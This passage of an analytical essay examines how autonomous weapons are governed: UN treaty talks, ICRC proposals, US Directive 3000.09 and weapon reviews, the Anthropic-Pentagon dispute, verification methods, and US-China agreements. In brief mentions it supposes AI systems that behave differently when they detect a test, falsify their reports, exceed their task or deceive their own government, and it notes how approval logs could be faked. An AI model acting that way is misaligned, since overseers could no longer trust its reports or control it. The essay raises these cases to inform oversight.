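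The chair also recorded an understanding that a weapon meets the characterization if people set only a category of target, such as armoured vehicles, because the system still selects which objects to attack. A weapon apparently falls outside it if the attackers have identified a specific group, such as one particular formation. The characterization would cover the invented search over the square, but probably not a Ukrainian drone that flies the last kilometre to a tank its pilot picked, even though the drone's tracker could jump to a bus passing the tank.

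All of this is provisional, since the report describes its characterization as open to change. A narrow reading would suit a state that wanted few duties, while a broad one could become unworkable if it counted every military weather station as part of a weapon.

### Rules about targets instead of predictions

The ICRC proposes to avoid some of these difficulties by restricting what autonomous weapons may attack. It wants to prohibit weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk striking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that armed groups could acquire them and police forces might use them.

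The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars, warships and missiles. Other objects become military only through their use, location or purpose. A civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and no image of the bus shows which. Because a tank is a military objective regardless of how it is being used, the rule would prevent many of the errors that occur when an object's status changes but its appearance doesn't. The December draft limited use to military objects, but the restriction had been removed by July.

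Compliance would be easier to demonstrate than "sufficient" predictability. Inspectors could examine a weapon's target profiles, and testers could put dummies of people in front of its sensors to see whether it attacked. But this evidence would go out of date with the next software update, since a drone that recognises tanks can usually be retrained to recognise people without new hardware.

The proposal would not solve the problem of look-alikes, because every intended target in the hypothetical search is already a military objective by nature. The ICRC accepts that a ban on attacking soldiers with autonomous weapons goes beyond existing law, since soldiers are generally lawful targets. States that consider existing law sufficient have little reason to agree to such a ban. The ICRC still regarded the July draft, which contained neither rule, as a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

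### The votes, and two more years

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also wanted states to turn the text into a treaty. In its *Box IV* statement in March (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), it asked delegates to delete the phrase that separated measures such as testing from states' legal obligations, so that the measures would become requirements. According to the coalition, over 70 states had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

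Russia told the parties in September that IHL already applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm attacks cause. That is possible for some uses, but showing it requires comparative evidence that armies have not published. The United States was more positive about the September draft and considered it a robust basis for further discussion, provided the text did not present policy as law. Both governments still opposed negotiating binding rules.

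*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October. Seven countries from different regions had called for 25 days of negotiations, leading to a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee at the CCW's Review Conference in November, proposed 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

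Those numbers were not enough under the consensus rule. The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a promise of further talks to develop rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and a diplomat from a country that wanted them called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to US and Russian opposition. The GGE will continue drafting until 2028 and will itself recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

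Under the new mandate, supporters can try to restore the deleted clauses, but the states that removed them in September can remove them again. Austria had warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the final week's disagreements. Ukraine's developers keep retraining their models, so the software that delegates argued about will have changed many times by 2028.

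## How states approve and oversee their own systems

While diplomats are still drafting rules, officials of the state that buys an unpredictable weapon are best placed to keep it out of service. Suppose an army orders the vehicle-hunting weapon from the earlier examples. Engineers test prototypes, lawyers check whether its use would be lawful, and senior officials approve it. Crews then use it in war while the contractor sends new software every few weeks.

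### The weapon review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty begins before a finished product exists, and a state that buys a weapon abroad must still make its own determination. Each state chooses its own procedure and does not have to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but Pentagon policy also requires a legal review of new weapons.

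Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For the vehicle hunter, the answer depends on how much of the traffic is civilian. A sensible reviewer would attach conditions, such as approving the weapon for a small area with closed roads and forbidding it on an open highway. To set them, the reviewer needs the engineers' figures for each setting. A lawyer told only that the software classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly could approve it for a road where half of its detections would be wrong.

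The review works best on a weapon that stays the same. If developers retrain the software weekly, they produce 52 versions a year, but a team that needs six weeks per review and does one at a time would finish only eight or nine. States therefore need a rule for which updates reopen the review. A new type of target or a new sensor clearly should. For smaller changes, testers could run the new version and an older one on the same stored images, and reopen the review if their answers differ on more than, say, 5 images in 10,000. The older version should be the last one that lawyers reviewed. If testers compare each version only with the previous week's, ten updates that each change 4 answers in 10,000 would all pass, although together they could change up to 40.

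A review before launch cannot cover what a weapon learns in flight, so a reviewer would have to require that the weapon stop learning before launch, or check firm limits on what the learning may change.

Reviews are also harder when systems are networked. An army with four types of sensor, five classifiers and three launchers can combine one of each in 60 ways, and separate reviews of the 12 parts would not show how any combination behaves. Software that only recommends targets may get no review, because a state can argue that it is not a weapon. But the treaty also covers a "means or method of warfare", and there is a good case that this software qualifies, since the choice of whom to strike may depend more on it than on the missile.

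### Directive 3000.09

The United States has published its approval rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. The second version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Even within the Pentagon, this rule is described loosely. An unnamed official says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already pointed out that the 2012 version contained no such requirement, and the 2023 version did not add one. A commander who sets the area, time and type of target and then lets the weapon select the individual targets could meet the standard.

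In the United States, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon goes through a second review before it is fielded, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering.

The directive's testing rules are demanding as written. The weapon has to work as anticipated in realistic environments against an adversary who adapts. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. After a software change, testers must run regression tests to check that safety features still work. But the directive doesn't set acceptable error rates, so reviewers decide case by case how much evidence is enough.

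| Stage | US check | A fault it could catch | How the fault could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | First senior review | The design has no reliable way to stop an attack | The weapon falls under an exemption |
| Before fielding | Operational tests, legal review, second senior review | Too many false alarms on busy roads | The trials had too few civilian vehicles, or an official waived the senior review |
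| Software update | Regression tests | The new version confuses tractors with tanks | The stored tests contain no tractors |
| Use | Operators, commanders and logs | Repeated strikes on one kind of lorry | Nobody learns what the weapon hit |

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, do not need the senior reviews. Neither do supervised systems that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. The second exemption makes sense for a ship under missile attack, but it would also seem to cover a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and the best-documented failures of supervision involved Patriots. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal check.

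The directive also excludes mines, unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides remotely, and cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can already run fully autonomously but enter service as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy. A new order could therefore change such a weapon's legal category without any change to its hardware.

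Targeting software is the largest gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that officials read the directive as covering drones and munitions, although the directive's definition depends on what a system does. The paper proposes to include any software that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would cover a program that assigns targets to drones and orders them to fire, but not one that sends a list of targets to a reviewer who has 96 seconds for each. The paper also says that its definition would bring in any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which is much broader and might cover the second program too. A revised directive would have to choose between the two wordings.

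The deputy secretary of defence may waive one or both senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense. A law enacted for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI law and policy. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the system and how long the waiver will last. At the pace of strikes in the Iran war, the military could use a weapon under a waiver for most of a campaign before Congress learned of it.

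On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, so some of the 2023 rules may already have changed. An annual review suits software that changes quickly, though Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy in this field can be out of date in six months.

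### Fewer testers, faster buying

Congress created the position of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether weapons work under realistic conditions. The services run most of the tests, but they want their programmes to continue. In 1985, the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, after realistic tests showed that it improved too little on existing weapons.

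In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to stop using contractors. He said this would save more than $300 million a year and remove duplication, and some of the office's work may well have duplicated the services' own. But the cut left about half as many people to test learning software, which takes more effort to test than a gun because the work starts again with each large update.

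The Pentagon's AI policy moved in the same direction. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy called for an "AI-first" force, and NSPM-11 replaced the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance. The new memorandum pushes for speed, but it also requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", standard testing methods within 120 days, and plans for an AI test range if Congress funds it. It defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside intended operating conditions, which is a harder standard than reliability and much closer to what an open environment demands. It sets no threshold for any of these qualities, and a classified annex contains additional rules.

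The Pentagon has moved quickly to create new organisations and procedures. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth created a single manager for uncrewed systems in the summer and issued guidance in the autumn meant to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. By December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make it clearer who is responsible for an accident, but if it also judged its own tests, its staff would have little incentive to report that a weapon was not ready.

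### British and Chinese rules

The UK's policy on dependable AI, JSP 936, applies to all defence AI, including software that only gives advice. It would therefore cover a British version of the system that recommended the school in Minab, whereas Directive 3000.09 would probably not cover the American one. The British policy also requires each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for its AI. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight", which is no more exact than the American wording. The bigger practical difference is that the British policy covers a system's whole life and directs developers to define the limits of its use, although the ministry still judges its own compliance.

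China has published principles but much less about who approves a weapon or what tests it must pass. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, operate without human control for the whole task, cannot be terminated, have indiscriminate effects, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature addresses unpredictability more directly than anything in the American definition. But the text suggests that a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable. If so, even a weapon that recognises targets very badly might be acceptable if a timer shuts it down after ten minutes.

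### When the supplier sets conditions

Armies increasingly use general-purpose models from commercial developers, who can attach conditions to their use. The Pentagon wants suppliers to permit "any lawful use", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused to allow its model Claude to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

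Reliability was central to the first refusal. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence. He objected that current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability research, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions.

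The two sides disagreed more about who decides when a model is ready than about what to build that year. Each has part of the knowledge needed for that decision, since the developer knows how its model fails in thousands of tests and the military knows the mission, the enemy and the other safeguards around the model. Neither published failure rates for a weapon. The evidence on hidden instructions, inconsistent answers and agents that exceed their task supports Amodei's judgement about letting language models control weapons. It has little bearing on the small image-recognition networks that guide most autonomous drones, and the Pentagon can obtain those networks elsewhere.

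The Pentagon's case is strongest on accountability. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and a commander cannot rely on a supplier that might object during an operation. This gives the Pentagon good reason to choose another supplier, but less reason to punish the one that refused.

On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The Iran war began the next day, with Claude still in use alongside Maven. The courts have since divided:

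- On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures that Anthropic had challenged there. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.
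- In late September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain label, finding "ample support" for it. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon relied on two laws, and challenges under one of them go straight to the Washington court. That court does not hear appeals from California, so its ruling did not overturn the earlier California one. As of late September, the company still carried the label under one law but had won against the other measures.

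NSPM-11 now requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on changes helps with testing, because a silent update would turn the model into a version nobody had reviewed. But the ban on disabling systems removes one possible emergency stop. A developer that discovered a model sometimes falsified its reports could warn the Pentagon but not withdraw the model. Contracts could reduce that danger by requiring suppliers to report serious faults immediately and the military to record its response.

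*Defining Autonomy* proposes that the military own the software that coordinates its drones, though private firms would build it. Ownership would protect the military if a supplier changed its mind, but government engineers would then need enough skill to find faults themselves.

### What secrecy removes

When a driverless car hits someone in the United States, its operator may have to report the crash to a regulator, the injured person can sue, and reporters can visit the street. Any of these can reveal a fault the company missed. Much of this scrutiny is absent for military systems. Foreign victims rarely get a hearing in the attacking state's courts. US law also protects contractors from many claims over designs the government approved, provided that they told the government about the dangers they knew of. That condition at least gives contractors a reason to disclose faults privately.

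Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department was still largely silent three years later. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons have been reviewed or whether a review has ever stopped one. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for open reviews and few waivers, and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA.

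Armies have reason to keep some of this information secret. If a report disclosed that a drone misses tanks under a certain kind of net, an enemy could use that net to hide its tanks. But armies could publish the number of reviews, rejections and waivers without exposing such weaknesses, and inspectors with security clearances could read the rest. The Pentagon could also publish old failures once it had fixed them.

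### Remedies

Staged approval would let an army gather evidence before it takes the full risk. The vehicle hunter could first fly over real traffic and only mark targets, while people check each mark. If it passed 3,000 civilian vehicles without flagging any, its false-alarm rate in those conditions would probably be below 1 in 1,000. Next, it could strike with an operator's approval, and later act alone in a small closed area. But an enemy may not bother to deceive a drone that cannot yet shoot, so the early stages could make it look better than it is.

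Incident databases help because a single unit may not see a rare fault often enough to recognise it. Suppose ten units each fly the same weapon 300 times, and a fault appears on average once in 1,000 flights. A unit that sees the fault once may put it down to bad luck. The chance that at least one of the ten units sees it twice or more is about 31 per cent. If all ten share their reports, the chance that the database contains at least two cases is about 80 per cent.

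A database contains only the failures that somebody notices, so an army could also investigate a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone complained. If 5 per cent of strikes were wrong, a careful check of 100 chosen at random would almost certainly find at least one. Investigators would need logs of the software's inputs and the operator's actions, and somebody outside the unit would have to be able to read them.

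On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and give details of its AI safety testing. According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid AI-planned attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define those levels. The reporting duty would do more to catch unpredictable behaviour, because Congress can check whether a report arrived. Independent testers would make the reports more credible if they could choose their own scenarios and send their findings to Congress without the programme's approval.

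### Commanders' interest in weapons that work

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the new update because he trusts the military to put reliability first. Commanders have strong reasons to do so, since an unreliable weapon wastes ammunition, gives away positions and can kill their own troops. Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the United States could also lose access to foreign bases and airspace after a friendly-fire incident, and that an enemy might provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. The designers of the F-16's ground-avoidance system worked hard to prevent false alarms because pilots would otherwise have switched it off.

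Militaries want reliable weapons, but the people who can fix a faulty one don't always act on reports from those who use it. During the Second World War, US submarine crews reported that their Mark 14 torpedoes ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode. The Navy's ordnance bureau at first blamed the crews. In 1942, submariners proved the depth fault by firing torpedoes through a net, but the Navy did not correct the last major fault until late 1943. Before the war, the Navy had kept the torpedo's magnetic exploder secret from most crews and had hardly tested it with live warheads.

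The crews at least knew that the ships had not sunk. A drone that circles all day without attacking will also draw complaints quickly, but when a drone destroys a farm lorry and reports an armoured vehicle, the strike may look like a success from the launch site. A military's self-interest is therefore a better safeguard against missed targets and friendly fire than against civilian deaths, and it can favour a weapon that strikes too readily over one that strikes less often. Horowitz does not rely on self-interest alone. He told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions to use force, so that a future defence secretary could not remove it by revising a directive.

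## What states can agree and verify between them

A rival government can't demand reports from the Pentagon as Congress can. If two states promised each other that a person would approve every strike, each would have to trust the other or find a way to check.

### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

Software guides some Ukrainian drones over the last stretch of their flight. A technician can install it in minutes, and the same airframe, camera and warhead can fly with or without it.

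Suppose a treaty requires an operator's approval for each strike, and one party owns 10,000 identical armed drones. Inspectors pick 100 at random and find the approval step switched on in all of them. By the rule of three, they can be fairly sure that fewer than 3 per cent of the drones had it switched off that day. But the owner could remove the approval step from all 10,000 that night with a software update.

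A more thorough inspection could also give away secrets. An inspector who copied the recognition network could use the copy to find a paint pattern that hides tanks from it. The attackers in the Go experiments only had to run positions through KataGo's network, so even letting inspectors submit test images and see the results might reveal too much.

### What nuclear inspectors can count

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules. Inspectors could visit bases with deployed weapons up to ten times a year, pick a missile and count its warheads. If a state had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 20 checks an 88 per cent chance. Adding warheads to hundreds of missiles is slow, visible work, so an inspection that found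 no violations remained informative for some time.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a check used under an earlier treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked alike from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart without opening them by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent check, because no instrument can show in advance that a system will cause harm, and methods for reading a network's inner workings are too immature to convince all experts.

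Chemical weapons plants are large enough to find and count, and states have declared 97 of them under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The convention also lets a state demand an inspection of a suspicious site, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no state has ever done so. Such a right would be hard to use for military AI, because a drone's targeting software fits on a memory card and a state would not know which site to name.

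### Ways to check software

Inspectors could begin by checking whether a drone has a radio receiver or fibre-optic cable. If it has neither, nobody can control it or approve its attacks after launch. A receiver doesn't prove that someone controls the drone, because the software can ignore the signals. Inspectors can also measure fuel and count munitions, which limit the damage a drone can do whatever its software does. A treaty could require a physical switch between the computer and the detonator that only a radio command can close, and inspectors could trace its wiring without seeing the recognition software. The owner could later bypass the switch with a short piece of wire. Tamper-evident seals would reveal this on stored drones, but soldiers have to break the seals to use the drones.

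*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building verification into the AI chips in data centres. Such chips could help enforce rules about large language models, but armies can train the small recognition networks used on drones with far less computing power. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that computing power may be a better indicator of risk in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test the idea. The idea looks doubtful for recognition software, since satellite-image models with 86 million parameters did nearly as well as models with 1.8 billion.

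Sealed logs would record each engagement, including the image, the time and the operator's command. After each entry, the army would send a neutral body the entry's digital fingerprint, computed with random characters added so that nobody could guess the contents. If a strike were later disputed, the army could open that entry, and anyone could check whether it matched the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had altered the entry since the army sealed it, but the entry could still have been false from the start. For example, a program could press "approve" for every target after a random delay of about a minute, and the log would look as if a person had done it. An army could also leave loggers off some drones. If the other side counted 500 drone strikes but found only 430 entries, it could ask about the missing 70, though the army might say that artillery caused them.

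Cryptography can give stronger evidence of which software ran. A chip with a secret key can sign the fingerprint of the program it loads, though both sides would have to trust whoever made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular network produced a particular answer from a particular image, without revealing the network, but such proofs are slow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a test in which proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters took 803 seconds on a data-centre chip. If the time fell in proportion to size, a network with 86 million parameters would need about five seconds. An army could produce a proof for each strike from recordings after the flight, but not for every image a drone examines. It could still cheat by wiring a second computer to the trigger or feeding the approved network a false image.

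Observers at an exercise could watch 300 simulated attacks, some under jamming, and check whether any drone fired without approval. If none did, that would put the failure rate below 1 per cent for the software used that day. But software can behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

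Watching how drones behave in combat is the military counterpart of a road test. If they keep hitting moving vehicles long after jammers have cut every radio link, they are probably steering themselves. Even then, an observer could not easily tell whether the pilot or the drone had chosen the target.

These methods work better together, since satellite counts can expose gaps in a log and surprise visits can find bypassed switches. None of them can show that the person who pressed "approve" had the time and evidence to judge the target. A rule that kept all armed drones 20 km from a disputed border would be much easier to check, because radar can find most drones whatever software they run. It would also make two automated forces less likely to trigger each other. However, it would ban even carefully supervised drones from the area.

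### The incentive to loosen control

*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) says that Washington and Beijing each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage. A simple game shows why that worry is hard to overcome. Two states, A and B, each decide whether to keep tight human control over their weapons or loosen it to act faster. Each cell gives A's payoff first and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

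| | B keeps control | B loosens control |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A loosens control | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps control, A gets 4 by loosening control and 3 by keeping it. If B loosens control, A gets 2 by loosening it too and 0 by keeping it, because A's operators are still approving shots while B's weapons fire. Each state therefore does better by loosening control whatever the other does, so both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had kept control.

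Now suppose that loosening control costs its owner an amount c, because an unpredictable weapon hits the owner's troops, wastes munitions or starts a fight the owner did not want. Loosening is then worth 4 − c against a state that keeps control and 2 − c against one that loosens. If A believes that B will keep control with probability q, keeping control is worth 3q to A on average, while loosening is worth 2q + 2 − c. Keeping control is the better choice when

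q > 2 − c

| Cost of loosening to its owner | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| c below 1 | Loosen, whatever the other state does |
| c between 1 and 2 | Keep control if q is above 2 − c |
| c above 2 | Keep control, whatever the other state does |

If c is above 2, states will keep control without inspections. If c is between 1 and 2, the situation is stable when both states keep control and also when both loosen it, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do. At 1.5, for example, a government keeps control only if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections or talks that raised its estimate of that likelihood from 40 to 60 per cent would lead it to keep control, even if neither side's weapons changed.

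The cost c includes only harm that the owner feels, which leaves out most harm to foreign civilians. Governments also act on their estimate of c, and a government that has never tested its drones against a clever opponent may underestimate it.

High stakes weaken restraint too. If every payoff in the first table doubles and c stays at 1.5, both states loosen again, because the thresholds rise to 2 and 4. Ukraine's position is similar. If autonomous navigation helps drones reach their targets as much as Bondar estimates, a country fighting for survival will accept many accidents.

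When c is small, the threat of retaliation can still support restraint if the game repeats. The proposal for data-centre chips relies on this, because each state would expect the others to stop complying if it cheated. In the original game, cheating gains a state 1 point in the current round. If the other side detects it and loosens control for good, the cheater loses 1 point in every later round. For a state that values each round at 90 per cent of the one before, those losses add up to nine times the gain. Cheating then lowers the state's expected score once the chance of detection exceeds one in nine, or about 11 per cent.

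Verification can therefore miss many violations and still work between patient states. But if a state values each round half as much as the one before, detection has to be certain, and a government that fears losing a war this year will discount the future at least that steeply. False alarms are also dangerous, because a mistaken accusation could end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

### Declarations without inspectors

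Governments have so far chosen measures that require no inspection. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. Endorsing states accept that they should test systems throughout their life cycles, train users to avoid automation bias, and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed left this out.

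The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, have produced similar texts with shrinking support from the major powers.

| Summit | States endorsing the final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

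The later texts were more specific, so the fall in numbers may not mean that states care less about the subject. But an agreement on military AI without the United States or China leaves out the two states whose choices most influence those of other states.

Declarations of this kind can still act as confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control and point to such measures as the alternative. Two Cold War agreements are good models. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea barred ships from simulating attacks on each other and required the two navies to meet every year to review what had gone wrong.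 Similar rules would suit drones, because the other side's crews can see at once whether a drone has kept its distance.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Rivals can have selfish reasons to want people in each other's chain of command. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm; sunlight on clouds had set off the warning. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each state might therefore insist that its adversaries keep humans in control. People can also wrongly overrule a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did, but a person's doubt at least slows a nuclear launch.

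In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. President Trump raised AI with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, supported putting AI on the agenda but called scepticism about official talks appropriate. The two leaders then agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

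After a summit in Washington that September, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue in November and that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still called it AI. More seriously, it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026). The two militaries also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

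A communication channel between governments is useful only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. If the two governments agreed in advance which events require contact, silence would be harder to excuse. They could, for example, promise to report within 15 minutes if either lost control of an armed drone within 50 km of the other's forces.

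The caller also has to be believed. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on the researcher Chris Meserole, warn that a state may be unable to explain convincingly why its AI failed or to promise that the failure won't recur. A sealed log would help. An army would have good reason to open the entry if it wanted to prove a strike was an accident, but not if it was hiding a violation. The log would show that nobody had invented the explanation afterwards, though it could not rule out a staged accident.

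In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. His words, quoted in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), support two very different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with the technology, which would cover every drone strike. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A president could satisfy this second rule by ordering a war and then letting software select every target.

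Voice of America reported that month that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the understanding. China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An oral understanding can still help if it leads each government to expect more restraint from the other. But the two sides have no common text to cite if they later disagree about what they promised, and Bessent has already described the understanding in two different ways.

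### Scientists, and limits that nobody can verify

Fujimoto and Benz, of the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control because, they argue, diplomats lack the tools to define or measure the risks of military AI. They want researchers to work out which parts of a system inspectors could examine without exposing secrets, how to monitor computing power, and how to detect a gradual loss of human control. They also argue that states could not realistically enforce any agreement if they let current language models make military decisions, because a model might deceive its own government. This is probably right for promises about how a model will decide, but it is too sweeping for a rule that keeps drones away from a border, since the other side can see the drones.

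Sceptics argue that limits nobody can verify bind only scrupulous states. Their best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union helped found the convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. Fujimoto and Benz accept that military AI is likely to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has many civilian uses. They reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true but doesn't make verification any easier.

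The American side of the same history is more encouraging. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, saying that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States also had nuclear weapons to fall back on, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. In the game's terms, c was high for Washington and apparently looked lower to Moscow. The sceptics are right only about limits that a state would gain from breaking in secret. An army that cannot predict how its own weapons will behave has good reason to keep some limits anyway.

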